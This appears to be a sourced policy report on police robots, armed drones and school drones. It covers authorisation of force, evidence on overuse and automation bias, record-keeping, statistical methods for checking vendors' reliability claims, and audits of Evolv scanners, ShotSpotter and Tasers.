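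Splitting the work still makes sense, because steering a robot takes the operator's attention away from the rest of the situation. But it is hard to make sure that at least one person knows everything that matters when the weapon fires.

### Named authorisers, second opinions and refusals

One safeguard is to specify who may authorise force. San Francisco's short-lived policy of November 2022 allowed only the police chief and two deputies to authorise lethal force by robot. According to Government Fleet, the supervisors amended the policy to add that limit at the meeting where they approved it. California Globe reports that they also restricted lethal force to incidents where de-escalation and other alternatives had failed.

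A short list of senior officers who can authorise force shows who is accountable for the decision. It probably also makes robot force rarer, because an officer has to reach someone on the list and explain why it is needed. But ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate* calls the list a "perfunctory check" that leaves the police with full power to authorise a killing. Requiring that alternatives had failed was a stronger limit, although a police officer would still have judged whether they had.

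Seniority also doesn't give the authoriser a better view, since a chief across town knows only what people at the scene report. An authorisation should therefore describe the situation it covers, such as "the man in the grey jacket, while he is holding the rifle and nobody else is in the room". If any of that changes, the operator has to ask again. This would have protected the brother with the crutch if the description had been good enough to tell the two men apart.

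A second person's confirmation helps most when that person has different information. Two people watching the same blurred video may make the same mistake, while an officer with a view through a window might catch it.

The operator may be the last person to see the target before the weapon fires, and so needs a right to refuse. In Dallas, when Sergeant Josh Hertel worried about the strength of the blast, Jeremy Borchardt replied that the team already had authority to use deadly force, which didn't address Hertel's concern. A useful rule would require the team to answer the objection itself before proceeding. However, a mistaken refusal could leave a hostage to die.

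### Does safety make officers too ready to use force?

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argued after Dallas that police would overuse armed robots, because robots remove much of the danger to officers that now discourages some uses of force. It expected police to use robots more often as they became cheaper and more common. It thought overuse would be worse with Tasers and tear gas, because police see less at stake in using them. It also expected more mistakes, since a remote officer has a poorer sense of what is happening.

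In 2016 the ACLU accepted that killing by remote control might be appropriate in extraordinary situations. Its position was stricter by December 2022, when Stanley (2022) wrote for the organisation in *It’s Simply Too Dangerous to Arm Robots* that police should not use robots even to push or restrain people. He argued that risk-free remote force would "make it inevitable that force will be overused". He added that over 98% of police shootings since 2013 had led to no criminal charges, so the law would do little to restrain officers once they faced no physical danger.

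The Policing Project raises the related worry that police may use force more readily against a figure on a screen than against someone in front of them. It wants a moratorium on all use of force with robots, partly because so little research exists.

Defenders argue instead that keeping the officer safe can make lethal force less likely. Some officers shoot because they believe a suspect is about to kill them. An officer operating a robot from behind a wall does not have that fear, has more time to look, and can negotiate or use a Taser instead of a gun. Sinclair (2018), in *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*, would let a remotely piloted robot with a human partner use force, including deadly force where reasonable. He proposes that the more autonomous a robot is, the less lethal its weapons should be.

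This is a good argument for sending in a robot, but a weaker one for arming it. In Hyannis, an unarmed Spot robot helped police catch a man who had fired at them. A robot with a camera and a loudspeaker already lets officers keep their distance and talk. A weapon helps only when waiting has become dangerous, for example because a suspect is about to shoot a hostage. Officers who have time also don't always use it to wait, and in Dallas they used some of it to build a bomb.

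### What would settle the argument

Both sides could be right, because a robot could reduce a department's shootings while increasing its overall use of force. Suppose police handle 100 standoffs a year, shoot someone in four of them and use no force in the rest. They then buy a robot with a Taser. The Taser ends two standoffs that would otherwise have ended in a shooting, but commanders also use it in ten that would have ended in surrender an hour later. Shootings have halved, while the number of people subjected to force has risen from four to 14.

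To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to compare similar departments with and without armed robots, ideally choosing at random which departments got the robots first. They would need to count every use of force, with or without a robot, every injury to suspects, bystanders and officers, and every standoff that ended without force. Such a study is feasible for less-lethal weapons but would be nearly impossible for lethal ones, because American police have killed with a robot only once in ten years.

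The closest evidence concerns Tasers carried by officers. Chicago's police largely restricted Tasers to sergeants until 2010, when they began issuing them to patrol officers. In a 2018 study, the economists Bocar Ba and Jeffrey Grogger found that Taser use rose sharply after the change, while other kinds of force fell only a little. After the department retrained its officers, Taser use declined and began to replace other less-lethal force. Fewer officers were injured, but Ba and Grogger found no evidence that police fired their guns less.

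Chicago's experience supports the ACLU's prediction about less-lethal weapons, at least for the first period, and suggests that training can correct some of the overuse. It is less informative about robots, because an officer with a Taser still stands within a few metres of the suspect. Chicago also gave Tasers to many more people, whereas most armed robots would probably belong to a SWAT team or bomb squad.

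### Experiments and experience with killing at a distance

CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017) describes one of the first experiments on distance and killing. The psychologist Abraham Rutchick and colleagues gave more than 330 students the controls of a machine that appeared to grind up ladybugs. Some students were in the same room as the machine, while others operated it over Skype and believed it was elsewhere in California or in Virginia. They all had to kill at least two ladybugs and could then kill as many as they liked.

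The remote students killed more, and whether they thought the machine was in California or Virginia made little difference. This suggests that being in another room matters more than the distance in miles. If the same is true of police, an operator in a van outside the house would be affected about as much as a pilot in Austin.

But the students were killing harmless insects for no particular reason. They weren't afraid, and nobody's life was at stake. The experiment therefore supports the idea that distance makes killing easier, but it could not test the defenders' claim that keeping the operator safe prevents shootings caused by fear.

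Much of the research on military drone crews, who seem a better comparison, concerns the crews' own stress and trauma. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) notes that official US reports acknowledge hundreds of civilian deaths from drone attacks and that independent estimates reach the low thousands. These counts don't show how distance affects the decision to fire, because nobody knows how many civilians would have died if the same governments had sent soldiers or crewed aircraft, or had not attacked at all.

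Haiti has the same problem, though the pattern there fits the ACLU's warning. Researchers recorded 29 drone attacks from August to October 2025 and 57 from November to late January, according to bne IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months*. Gang leaders began surrounding themselves with civilians to deter strikes, but the authorities kept striking, according to an analysis reproduced by Small Wars Journal. In September 2025, drones aimed at a party attended by gang members killed four children playing in the street nearby.

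In Haiti, a clergyman told Il Post that drones had also helped police capture a strategic position near Kenscoff, where gangs killed 164 civilians in July and August 2026. Strikes slowed recently after gangs left neighbourhoods that had been frequent targets. The number of strikes therefore depends partly on how many targets there are, and an increase does not by itself prove that the pilots have become careless.

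### A robot that distracts a school shooter

A robot may be able to save lives without using a weapon. In *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, McClurg and Wagner (2025) asked 150 male university participants (average age 23.5) to play a school shooter in a virtual copy of Columbine High School. Each had five minutes to shoot as many simulated people as possible. In most versions, two robots, one on each floor, tried to get in the shooter's way.

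The robots steered themselves, using the school's cameras to track the shooter. Some followed him from five metres away, while others raced to where software predicted he would be five seconds later. In some versions they did nothing else, in some they also flashed lights and sounded a siren, and in others they released puffs of smoke as well. Each group had 30 participants.

| What the participant faced | Average number of victims |
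|---|---|
| No robot | 35.2 |
| Robot that got in the way | 32.1 |
| The same, with lights and siren | 29.2 |
| The same, with lights, siren and smoke | 18.8 |
| Robot that followed at a distance, with lights, siren and smoke | 24.8 |

The most effective robot reduced the number of victims by 47% compared with no robot, and this result remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the reduction came from smoke. Adding lights and a siren had no statistically significant effect. Mithril's school drones use both, but they are much faster than the robot and can also use force.

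The comparison with no robot is less certain than the comparison among the robots, because McClurg and Wagner describe the no-robot group in one place as part of the study and in another as taken from an earlier one. If it came from the earlier study, the groups may have differed in other ways. In the comparison among the robots, smoke and lights together cut the number of victims by 41%.

McClurg and Wagner argue that participants in such simulations behave much like real school shooters on measures such as shots fired and accuracy. But their simulated robots had no sensor errors or communication delays. A real shooter might learn to ignore a robot or destroy it, and smoke might slow people trying to escape. The experiment also had no police operator and no armed robot, so it provides no evidence on whether officers would use force too readily. It does suggest that there are options in a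 school shooting besides arming a robot or leaving it outside.

### When software advises the person who decides

Some police robots can now analyse their camera footage, and Nottinghamshire's robot dog has a camera meant to detect weapons. If the screen labels an object "weapon", the observer may stop looking for other explanations. Psychologists call excessive reliance on automated advice "automation bias".

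Holbrook and colleagues ran two experiments, with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images flash by, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it showed enemies or civilians. A robot gave a random answer, and participants could change their own before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

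When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% online. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, and they had no evidence that it was any good at the task.

The task was deliberately uncertain, though, and participants could not look at the marked image again, whereas a police observer often can. The participants also weren't trained for such decisions, and training seems to matter. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries. Both groups had seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice that they were told came from either an AI system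 or a human analyst.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9% of the time, compared with 9% for the public. These rates also include rounds in which the AI was right, so they are not comparable with those of Holbrook and colleagues. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, but they still did better after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this. The public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, so the cadets' greater familiarity with AI may explain part of the gap.

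The cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' attention to testing as good judgement, and it would be if the descriptions were reliable. A vendor's safety claim could influence a trained officer's decision to fire in the same way, whether or not it is true.

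Other research also suggests that professionals are less likely to defer to a machine when they do their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was much weaker, or absent, in studies where experts did a task that matched their real job. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, no participant with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. This is weaker evidence because people may not notice or admit deferring to a machine.

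Ignoring a system's correct advice can be just as deadly. The American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The crew believed their ship was in danger, so the case also supports the defenders' point about fear.

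Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request. A police department could require the observer to record what they see before the software's label appears. This takes a few seconds, which police usually have during a siege but may not have during a school shooting.

### What the records have to show

Nobody can review a decision properly without a record of what each person knew. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* requires officers to log every robot deployment "with all deployment details". The log goes to the assistant chief of operations or a designee. Under the short-lived November 2022 version, the assistant chief could also have authorised lethal force, and so might have received the record of their own decision.

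The phrase "all deployment details" is vague about what to record. The most important video is what appeared on the operator's screen, including any frozen or missing frames. The robot's own recording may be much clearer, which can make a reasonable mistake look reckless. The log should also include every command, with the times it was sent and received, and the exact words of the authorisation. If software gave advice, reviewers need to know what it was and whether the observer had already reached the same conclusion.

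The clocks on the robot and the operator's tablet have to agree, or the records may put events in the wrong order. For example, the robot's video might show a man dropping his gun at 10 seconds past the minute, while the tablet records the order to fire at 9 seconds past. It would look as if the operator fired while the man was still armed. But if the robot's clock is two seconds fast and the tablet's is right, the man dropped the gun a second before the order.

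A copy of the record should be stored away from the robot, which an explosion could destroy, and outside the control of both the vendor and the unit that used force. The record should also identify the device that sent each command. This could help investigators tell an officer's commands from those of an intruder who had joined the operator's session, which the Ghost Robotics flaw made possible.

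Records are of little use if nobody outside the police can see them. The public waited five years for the Dallas body-camera footage. In Haiti, even basic facts are missing, and Amnesty International's *Haiti* calls on the authorities to clarify who is operating the drones and under what legal framework.

Departments should also record each time a commander or operator refused a proposal to use force by robot, and how the standoff ended. Without these records, researchers could count how often police used armed robots but would struggle to tell whether the robots had replaced other kinds of force or added to them.

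## Which safety claims a police department can check

Police departments usually rely on the vendor to tell them how often a robot fails, how it stops and how well it resists intrusion. They can check some of these claims in an afternoon and others hardly at all. Even when the vendor is honest, how hard a claim is to check depends mainly on the kind of claim.

### Measuring, counting and searching

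A police department can check a robot's weight, speed, battery life and range with little more than a scale, a stopwatch and a tape measure. The smallest of New York's tactical robots, the Avatar, weighs about 25 pounds and has a range of up to about 300 metres, according to the NYPD. Two officers could check both figures in a morning. They would need to measure the range indoors as well, because a robot that works 300 metres away across an empty car park may lose its signal behind three concrete walls.

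Even simple figures are worth checking. Reported top speeds for Mithril's school drones range from 50 miles an hour to 100, the figure in the Dallas Observer's *Texas Schools Add Attack Drones To Protect Students*. Some of these figures may describe different conditions, but a police department could measure the top speed with a radar gun.

Reliability is harder to check because it concerns how often the robot works. One successful climb shows that a robot can get up a staircase, but a department would have to repeat the climb many times to learn how often it falls.

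Checking whether a robot fails safely means looking for conditions in which it doesn't. A demonstration is a limited check because the vendor chooses the building, charges the battery and knows what is about to happen. A department can and should switch off the controller while the robot is halfway up the stairs, because an unsafe response would disprove the vendor's claim, though passing the test shows only that the robot was safe on that staircase on that day. Testing every combination of just five kinds of floor, four ways of losing the signal, three battery levels and two payloads would take 120 tests.

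Checking security also requires a search for flaws, because successful runs don't rule them out. The Vision 60's command link had no authentication, but the robot could have completed thousands of missions without a problem until a stranger sent it a command. An attacker who knows about such a flaw can exploit it whenever they like. A department can compare its robot's model and software version with public lists of known flaws, but finding new ones takes a specialist.

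### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a robot has a probability *p* of failing each time someone uses it. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, a formula that *Sample Size for Pilot Studies and Precision Driven Experiments* (2017) applies to checking laboratory animals for disease. To find the highest failure rate that a clean series leaves plausible, testers usually look for the value of *p* that would produce such a series only 5% of the time:

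(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When *n* is large, this is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The table gives the exact results, assuming each trial takes 15 minutes.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 5 hours |
| 100 | 3% | 25 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 75 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 750 hours |

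The 14% is an upper limit, and the robot may fail much less often. But a robot that failed one time in seven would have nearly a 5% chance of passing 20 trials in a row. If a department then used that robot in ten operations, the chance of at least one failure would be 79%.

A single failure in 20 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 14% to about 22%. Testers may therefore want to discard the failed run, for example because the battery was old. In Police Chief Magazine's *Technology, Trust, and Taxpayer Dollars* (2026), Matthew Barter and Ian Adams advise police to define success before a test and keep to that definition.

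Mithril had demonstrated its drones 25 times by early 2026, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas company pitches drone response to school shootings*. Even if none of the demonstrations failed, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 11%. If each demonstration included ten flights, there would be 250 trials and that limit would fall to 1.2%, but only if the flights were independent of one another.

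### What the arithmetic assumes

Trials are independent if the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. Ten flights down the same corridor, on the same afternoon and over the same network, are not independent, because if the network is working well that afternoon, all ten will probably succeed.

The same problem affects backup equipment. WTXL's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* reports that Mithril keeps its drones at Deltona High School in boxes of three. If each drone had an 11% chance of failing to launch, and the failures were independent, all three would fail about once in 750 attempts. But a jammed lid or a lost connection could stop all three at once.

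*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows how to calculate the least confidence that a series of runs justifies when the runs may not be independent. Even when runs are independent, the number needed can be very large. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) mentions a target of one failure in 10,000 demands for the safety system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. By the formula above, 99% confidence in that figure would require about 46,000 runs without a failure.

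Software testers can run a program many times in a simulation, using randomly generated inputs. A robot vendor can do the same, and a department can ask for the results. But a simulated radio link is only as realistic as the vendor's assumptions about walls and interference.

The rule of three is also valid only if the trials resemble real use. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a study of self-driving vehicles, notes that when conditions change, engineers tend either to keep all their old evidence or to discard it all. It proposes giving the old evidence partial weight when there is good reason to believe the new conditions are no worse. In a much simplified version, a department with 600 clean searches of empty houses might count each as a quarter of a trial for searches of occupied ones. The upper limit on the failure rate would then be 2% instead of 0.5%. This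 method would be a poor fit for a robot that has had a weapon added, because the extra weight and recoil are good reason to expect worse performance.

Someone also has to notice the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before trusting a report that it found none. If a robot's video freezes for two seconds during a demonstration and then recovers, the audience may count the run as a success, even though the operator might have been about to fire when it froze.

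Software updates weaken the evidence further, because a change that fixes one fault can introduce another. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), reliability tests must be run on the software version that the claim covers, and every new version of a self-driving car's software needs some new road testing. For software based on machine learning, results from earlier versions are probably unusable.

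Researchers have since looked for ways to relax this strict standard. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that carry over earlier evidence if there is reason to believe the change improved the system. A police department would usually have to rely on the vendor's claim that it did. If the department restarted testing from zero every three months, it would need 33 clean trials a day to reach 3,000 before the next update. Refusing updates would keep the test results valid but leave known security flaws in place.

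### New York's policy as a worked example

In February 2026 the NYPD issued a separate policy for three kinds of tactical robot: Boston Dynamics' Spot (which the NYPD calls Digidog), the PackBot 525 and the Avatar. None of them carries weapons, and officers may not use them to immobilise a suspect. The policy shows what a large department tells the public about a robot's safety, but not how a department would check an armed robot.

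| Subject | What the NYPD states | Evidence it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | The robots and their controllers communicate by "encrypted and secure" radio, and users need login credentials | No named encryption standard, test or tester |
| Operator control | Operators stay at the scene and "maintain continuous control throughout use" | None |
| Falls | Causes include signal loss, stairs and slippery surfaces; sudden falls are rare, and a robot that falls stays mostly in the same place | No count of falls or hours of use |
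| Health effects | "No known studies" indicate harm to health when officers follow the manufacturer's specifications and police procedures | No study cited |
| Emergency stop | Nothing | None |

The NYPD attributes only practical advice to the manufacturers, who recommend keeping clear of a moving robot, giving it the right of way and letting only trained operators touch it or switch it off. One manufacturer also gives an instruction about handling the battery. The department presents the claims about encryption, control and falls as its own, so readers cannot tell whether its staff tested them or took them from the vendors.

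The claim of continuous control conflicts with the list of causes of falls, which includes loss of signal. An operator who has lost the signal cannot control the robot, however well trained. The claim makes sense as a rule that operators must stay at the tablet and pay attention, but it cannot be a guarantee that the radio link will hold.

A department could check the claim about falls if the wording were more precise. "Rare" could mean once in 50 staircases or once in 5,000. The same sentence covers a four-legged robot and two that run on tracks, which fall in different ways. "Mostly in the same location" is hard to reconcile with Boston Dynamics' warning that Spot may slide downhill after an emergency stop. A better claim would give, for each model, the number of falls per 100 staircases and the greatest distance a robot slid.

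The NYPD policy's statement that no known studies show harm to health is weak evidence of safety, because it would be true whether researchers looked and found no harm or nobody looked. Elsewhere in the policy, the NYPD warns that misuse of the robots can cause severe injury or death.

Boston Dynamics says Spot has an emergency stop, so New York's robots may have one even though the policy doesn't mention it. But the public can't learn from the policy who can stop a robot, or whether the stop works after the robot loses its signal.

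NYPD staff regularly test the robots' functions and batteries, and supervisors inspect the machines. Vendors undergo integrity reviews, and those that supply sensitive equipment or services also undergo background checks. These vendor checks may keep out a dishonest supplier, but they would not find a flaw in a robot's software.

The department could also collect better evidence with little extra work by logging faults during deployments, which test the robots under real conditions. Officers already log each deployment's date, time, place, purpose, operator and authoriser, but the policy doesn't require them to log faults, and the department keeps no video or sensor data from the robots. There are good privacy reasons not to keep video from inside people's homes, but a note that the picture froze for four seconds would reveal nothing private. After 100 logged deployments, the NYPD could replace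 "rare" with a measured fault rate.

New York has still published more than most police departments. Matthew Guariglia, an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Governing that most US police departments have no policies or standards for using robots and drones (*The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots*).

### The promises made for school drones

Some of Mithril's claims could be tested with a stopwatch. Its goals are to respond to an alarm within five seconds, locate the attacker in 15 and "neutralize" the threat in 60, according to NewsNation's *Texas startup using drones to stop active school shooters* (2026). But Blad reports that the pilots aim to confront the attacker in 15 seconds, which is harder than locating him. A school would need a single written definition of the 15-second goal before it could judge whether the company had met it.

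At 60 miles an hour, a drone covers about 400 metres in 15 seconds, enough to cross most schools, but closed doors and a wrong report of the attacker's location could delay it for much longer. A useful test would therefore start when a teacher presses the alarm, with the doors closed as in a lockdown and the pilots not told where the "attacker" is.

The attacker's position also matters because the first installation at Deltona was meant to cover "a few strategic locations" rather than the whole school, a company representative told WTXL. A response time measured in the cafeteria, which has drones nearby, would not apply to a distant classroom.

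The company's claims about security are vaguer. Its chief executive, Justin Marston, told the Dallas Observer that the risk of hacking was relatively low because the drones were American-made and the command software was heavily encrypted. He described the technology as secure enough to deal with "bored high schoolers", a low standard for a system that might attract a determined attacker. Marston has worked in cybersecurity and may well have built good protections, but he cited no test of them. Where a drone was made is also poor evidence of its security, since Ghost Robotics, the maker of the Vision 60, is American too.

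Marston offers joint exercises with a Texas school district and the FBI as evidence that the system works. *3 states are testing out drones as a way to stop school shootings* (Central Florida Public Media, 2026) also reports his claim that every officer who had seen a live demonstration would want the drones. Officers can usefully judge whether a siren or a strobe light would help them, but they can't learn from watching one demonstration how often the link to Austin fails. Kenneth Trump, a school security consultant, told the broadcaster that there was no guarantee the drones would work beyond demonstrations.

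The Texas Tribune watched one of the exercises at a high school in Boerne, Texas, during the winter holidays, with police and emergency workers in the building and actors playing the injured. Starting without students is sensible, since nobody should fly these drones at speed among them, but it leaves out the crowd that a pilot would face.

### Who does the checking

There appears to be no published survey of how police check robots before buying them. Research on other police technology suggests that few departments have the staff to do it well. Roughly three-quarters of the more than 18,000 US law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers, and therefore very few IT specialists, according to *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, a Federation of American Scientists memo on software that writes police reports. The memo concludes that departments typically can't tell which products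 protect confidential information effectively.

Larger departments have problems too. CNA's *Technology Assessment Summary* (2025) reviewed 29 assessments of police technology done under a US Justice Department programme against violent crime. It found that demand for IT was growing while staffing was "stagnant or insufficient", and that agencies lacked robust procedures for managing their technology. The assessments dealt mainly with records and dispatch systems, but a department without enough IT staff for those is unlikely to have someone free to look for flaws in a robot.

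Survey figures from the National Policing Institute, a research organisation, show that 61% of agencies had a person or committee responsible for governing AI, but 44% had given no staff AI-specific training. Only 32% were trying out or evaluating AI tools. An agency may therefore have someone to approve a product but nobody who knows how to test it.

Any police department can check some claims about a robot by timing its battery or switching off its controller. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that the skills to evaluate general-purpose AI are too scarce for every police force to have them, and that most of those involved cannot scrutinise vendors' claims at all. That is too pessimistic for simple tests like these, but much closer to the truth for encryption and for software that identifies weapons.

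The advice available to buyers gives them little help in checking safety claims. Police1's *How to Buy Tactical Robots* recommends starting with vendors' websites, reading testimonials from satisfied customers and meeting vendors at trade shows. It suggests questions about carry handles and underwater use, and one about protection against hacking, but none about what the robot does when it loses its signal. It also doesn't suggest having an independent party test the vendors' answers.

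Barter and Adams offer a more rigorous method in Police Chief Magazine. A department tries the product in some cases, handles similar cases in the usual way and compares the results. This is a good way to find out whether a robot shortens standoffs, but a poor way to find rare failures, because there would be too few trials. A department that had 40 standoffs a year and used the robot in half of them would have only 20 trials a year. Barter and Adams also suggest working with a university, which could help a small department with the statistics.

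The knowledge needed to check a robot is divided among several people. SWAT officers know what they need to see before going through a door. Purchasing staff know how to write a contract, but may not know that a robot described as "encrypted" might still accept commands from strangers. IT staff would know this, but they may work for the city and never see the robot. War-surplus robots can arrive without any of these people checking them, because they come from the military without a sales contract or a vendor trying to win the department's business.

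Bomb technicians often know their robots better than the vendor's sales staff do. After years of using a robot, they know where its radio fails, how its arm behaves when fully extended and which batteries are unreliable, much of which is not in the manual. They can also recognise a demonstration that avoids the difficult parts, so a department that buys a robot without asking them ignores its best source of evidence.

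Their experience also counts as a long series of trials. A technician who ran the same robot every week for ten years without a serious failure would have about 500 clean runs, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.6%. But few robots keep the same software and parts for ten years. Police in West Covina used a robot on calls only every two or three months, or about 50 times in a decade, which would put the limit at 6%.

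Experienced teams still have accidents. In 2011, according to Governing, a San Francisco police robot dropped some old grenades and ran over them, but none exploded. Accidents like this are why a department should write down its failures instead of relying on what its technicians remember, though one accident doesn't show that the team was careless or the robot unreliable.

Technicians know from experience only how the robot performs in the tasks they have used it for. In Dallas, Borchardt had used one to place small charges on doors, but not to kill. Even after years of bomb disposal, technicians can't tell from that work whether the robot would accept commands from a stranger, because probably no stranger has tried to send any.

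## What outside tests have found and what buyers can demand

A department that can't check a claim itself has to rely on someone else's test. Outsiders have published few tests of police robots, but regulators, auditors and journalists have examined other products that public bodies bought largely because of the maker's claims. Three of the best-documented examples are Evolv's weapons scanners, the ShotSpotter gunshot detector and the Taser.

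### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, sells a walk-through scanner called Express to schools, stadiums and hospitals. It advertised that the scanner used AI to find weapons while people kept their belongings in their pockets and bags. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, filed a complaint alleging that Evolv had falsely advertised that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. More than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners.

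In October 2022, a scanner at one school reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. Officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. With any detector, a more sensitive setting catches more knives but also flags more laptops, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same setting. A school district in Rockford, Illinois, spent more than $2.5 million on scanners for five high schools. The scanners detected five knives but repeatedly gave false alarms for harmless devices such as laptops, according to NBC Chicago.

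New York's police tried AI-powered weapons scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days in 2024. The scanners gave 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans, a rate of 4.29%, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). They also detected 12 knives but no guns, and police would not say whether the knives were illegal, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. To learn how many weapons the scanners missed, police would also have had to search people who set off no alarm.

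Evolv advertised a test report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as validation by a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences (summarised in Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Evolv (2024) replied that the case concerned "past marketing language" and that the FTC had not challenged the technology's fundamental effectiveness. This is partly fair, because a scanner can be useful even if its advertising is false. In November 2026 an Evolv scanner detected a student's gun at a Texas high school, according to KLIF's *Gun Found At McKinney High* (2026), but one detection doesn't show how many guns the scanners miss.

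The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts, but it covered only about 237 of Evolv's 5,323 scanners. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) excluded any school that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying, presumably because it had been able to judge the product for itself. A police department that runs a weak trial may therefore find it harder to argue later that the vendor misled it. Evolv is still growing and added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026).

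### ShotSpotter's gunshot detectors

ShotSpotter, made by SoundThinking, uses microphones around a city to detect and locate gunfire. The company's staff review each sound before alerting the police. SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* reports an accuracy above 97% and a false positive rate of 0.5%.

City auditors have found much less evidence of gunfire. Chicago's Office of Inspector General examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 for its report *CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). Police had recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them and had found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556, or 9.1% of all the alerts and 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome.

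SoundThinking objects that a missing shell casing doesn't prove that nobody fired. The gunman may have picked it up, or witnesses may have left before the police arrived. This is a good objection. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* found that in June 2023 the city's police responded to 940 alerts, confirmed 122 as shootings, classed 47 as unfounded and could not settle the other 771. So the share of false alerts could have been anywhere from 5% to 87%.

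Both sides have claimed more than this evidence supports. In *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), Brad Lander, then New York City's comptroller, said the system sent officers out to loud noises "nearly 87 percent of the time". That figure counts every unsettled alert as false. But even the 5% that police classed as unfounded is ten times the company's figure.

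New York's contract did contain a performance standard, which ShotSpotter usually met. The contract scored the system like this:

score = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

False alerts raise this score because they count as alerts sent. In July 2022 ShotSpotter sent 95 alerts in Manhattan, missed seven shootings and wrongly dismissed 11, so it scored 84%, below the 90% target. Another 70 alerts, all false, would have raised the score just above the target. The auditors did not accuse the company of sending false alerts to raise its score, but the contract gave it no reason to avoid them.

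The penalty was also small. If ShotSpotter missed the target in a borough for two months of a quarter, the city got a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees, or about 4% of the borough's annual bill.

The auditors found some benefits. Police reached ShotSpotter alerts 1 minute and 38 seconds sooner than outdoor shootings reported by phone, although publicly available data had suggested a gap of five minutes. Nobody had phoned about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings. The police department rejected confirmed shootings as a measure of performance and refused to delay renewing its contract to allow a fuller evaluation. In February 2025 it renewed for three years, at about $21.8 million, according to SoundThinking (2025).

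Other cities are still divided. Detroit's council renewed its ShotSpotter contract by 5 votes to 4 in June 2026 (WRGA, *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract*, 2026). Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in 2024, but in November 2026 its council gave the city's purchasing chief 30 days to choose a replacement or explain the delay (Lum, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*, 2026).

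Phoenix voted in December 2026 to spend up to $6.1 million on a rival system, FireFLY. *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (Buchanan, 2026) reports that two reviews published that year found no consistent reduction in crime and no evidence that gunshot detectors improve public safety. Most of the research they covered was on ShotSpotter. Phoenix police say that FireFLY cut response times from 18 minutes to 12 in the areas it covers, but a commander conceded that too many other things had changed to credit FireFLY with the fall in crime there.

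### The Taser

Axon has claimed that the Taser is effective in the field up to 97% of the time. In 2019 APM Reports, a public radio investigative team, compared such claims with records from large police departments. Officers rated the weapon as much less effective, and in Los Angeles they rated it effective less than 60% of the time. APM Reports also found more than 250 fatal police shootings between 2015 and 2017 in which a Taser had first failed to stop the person.

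These numbers depend on how each department defines success, and figures on firing a Taser may leave out suspects who surrender at the sight of one. But an officer who expects the weapon to work almost every time may plan differently from one who expects it to fail two times in five.

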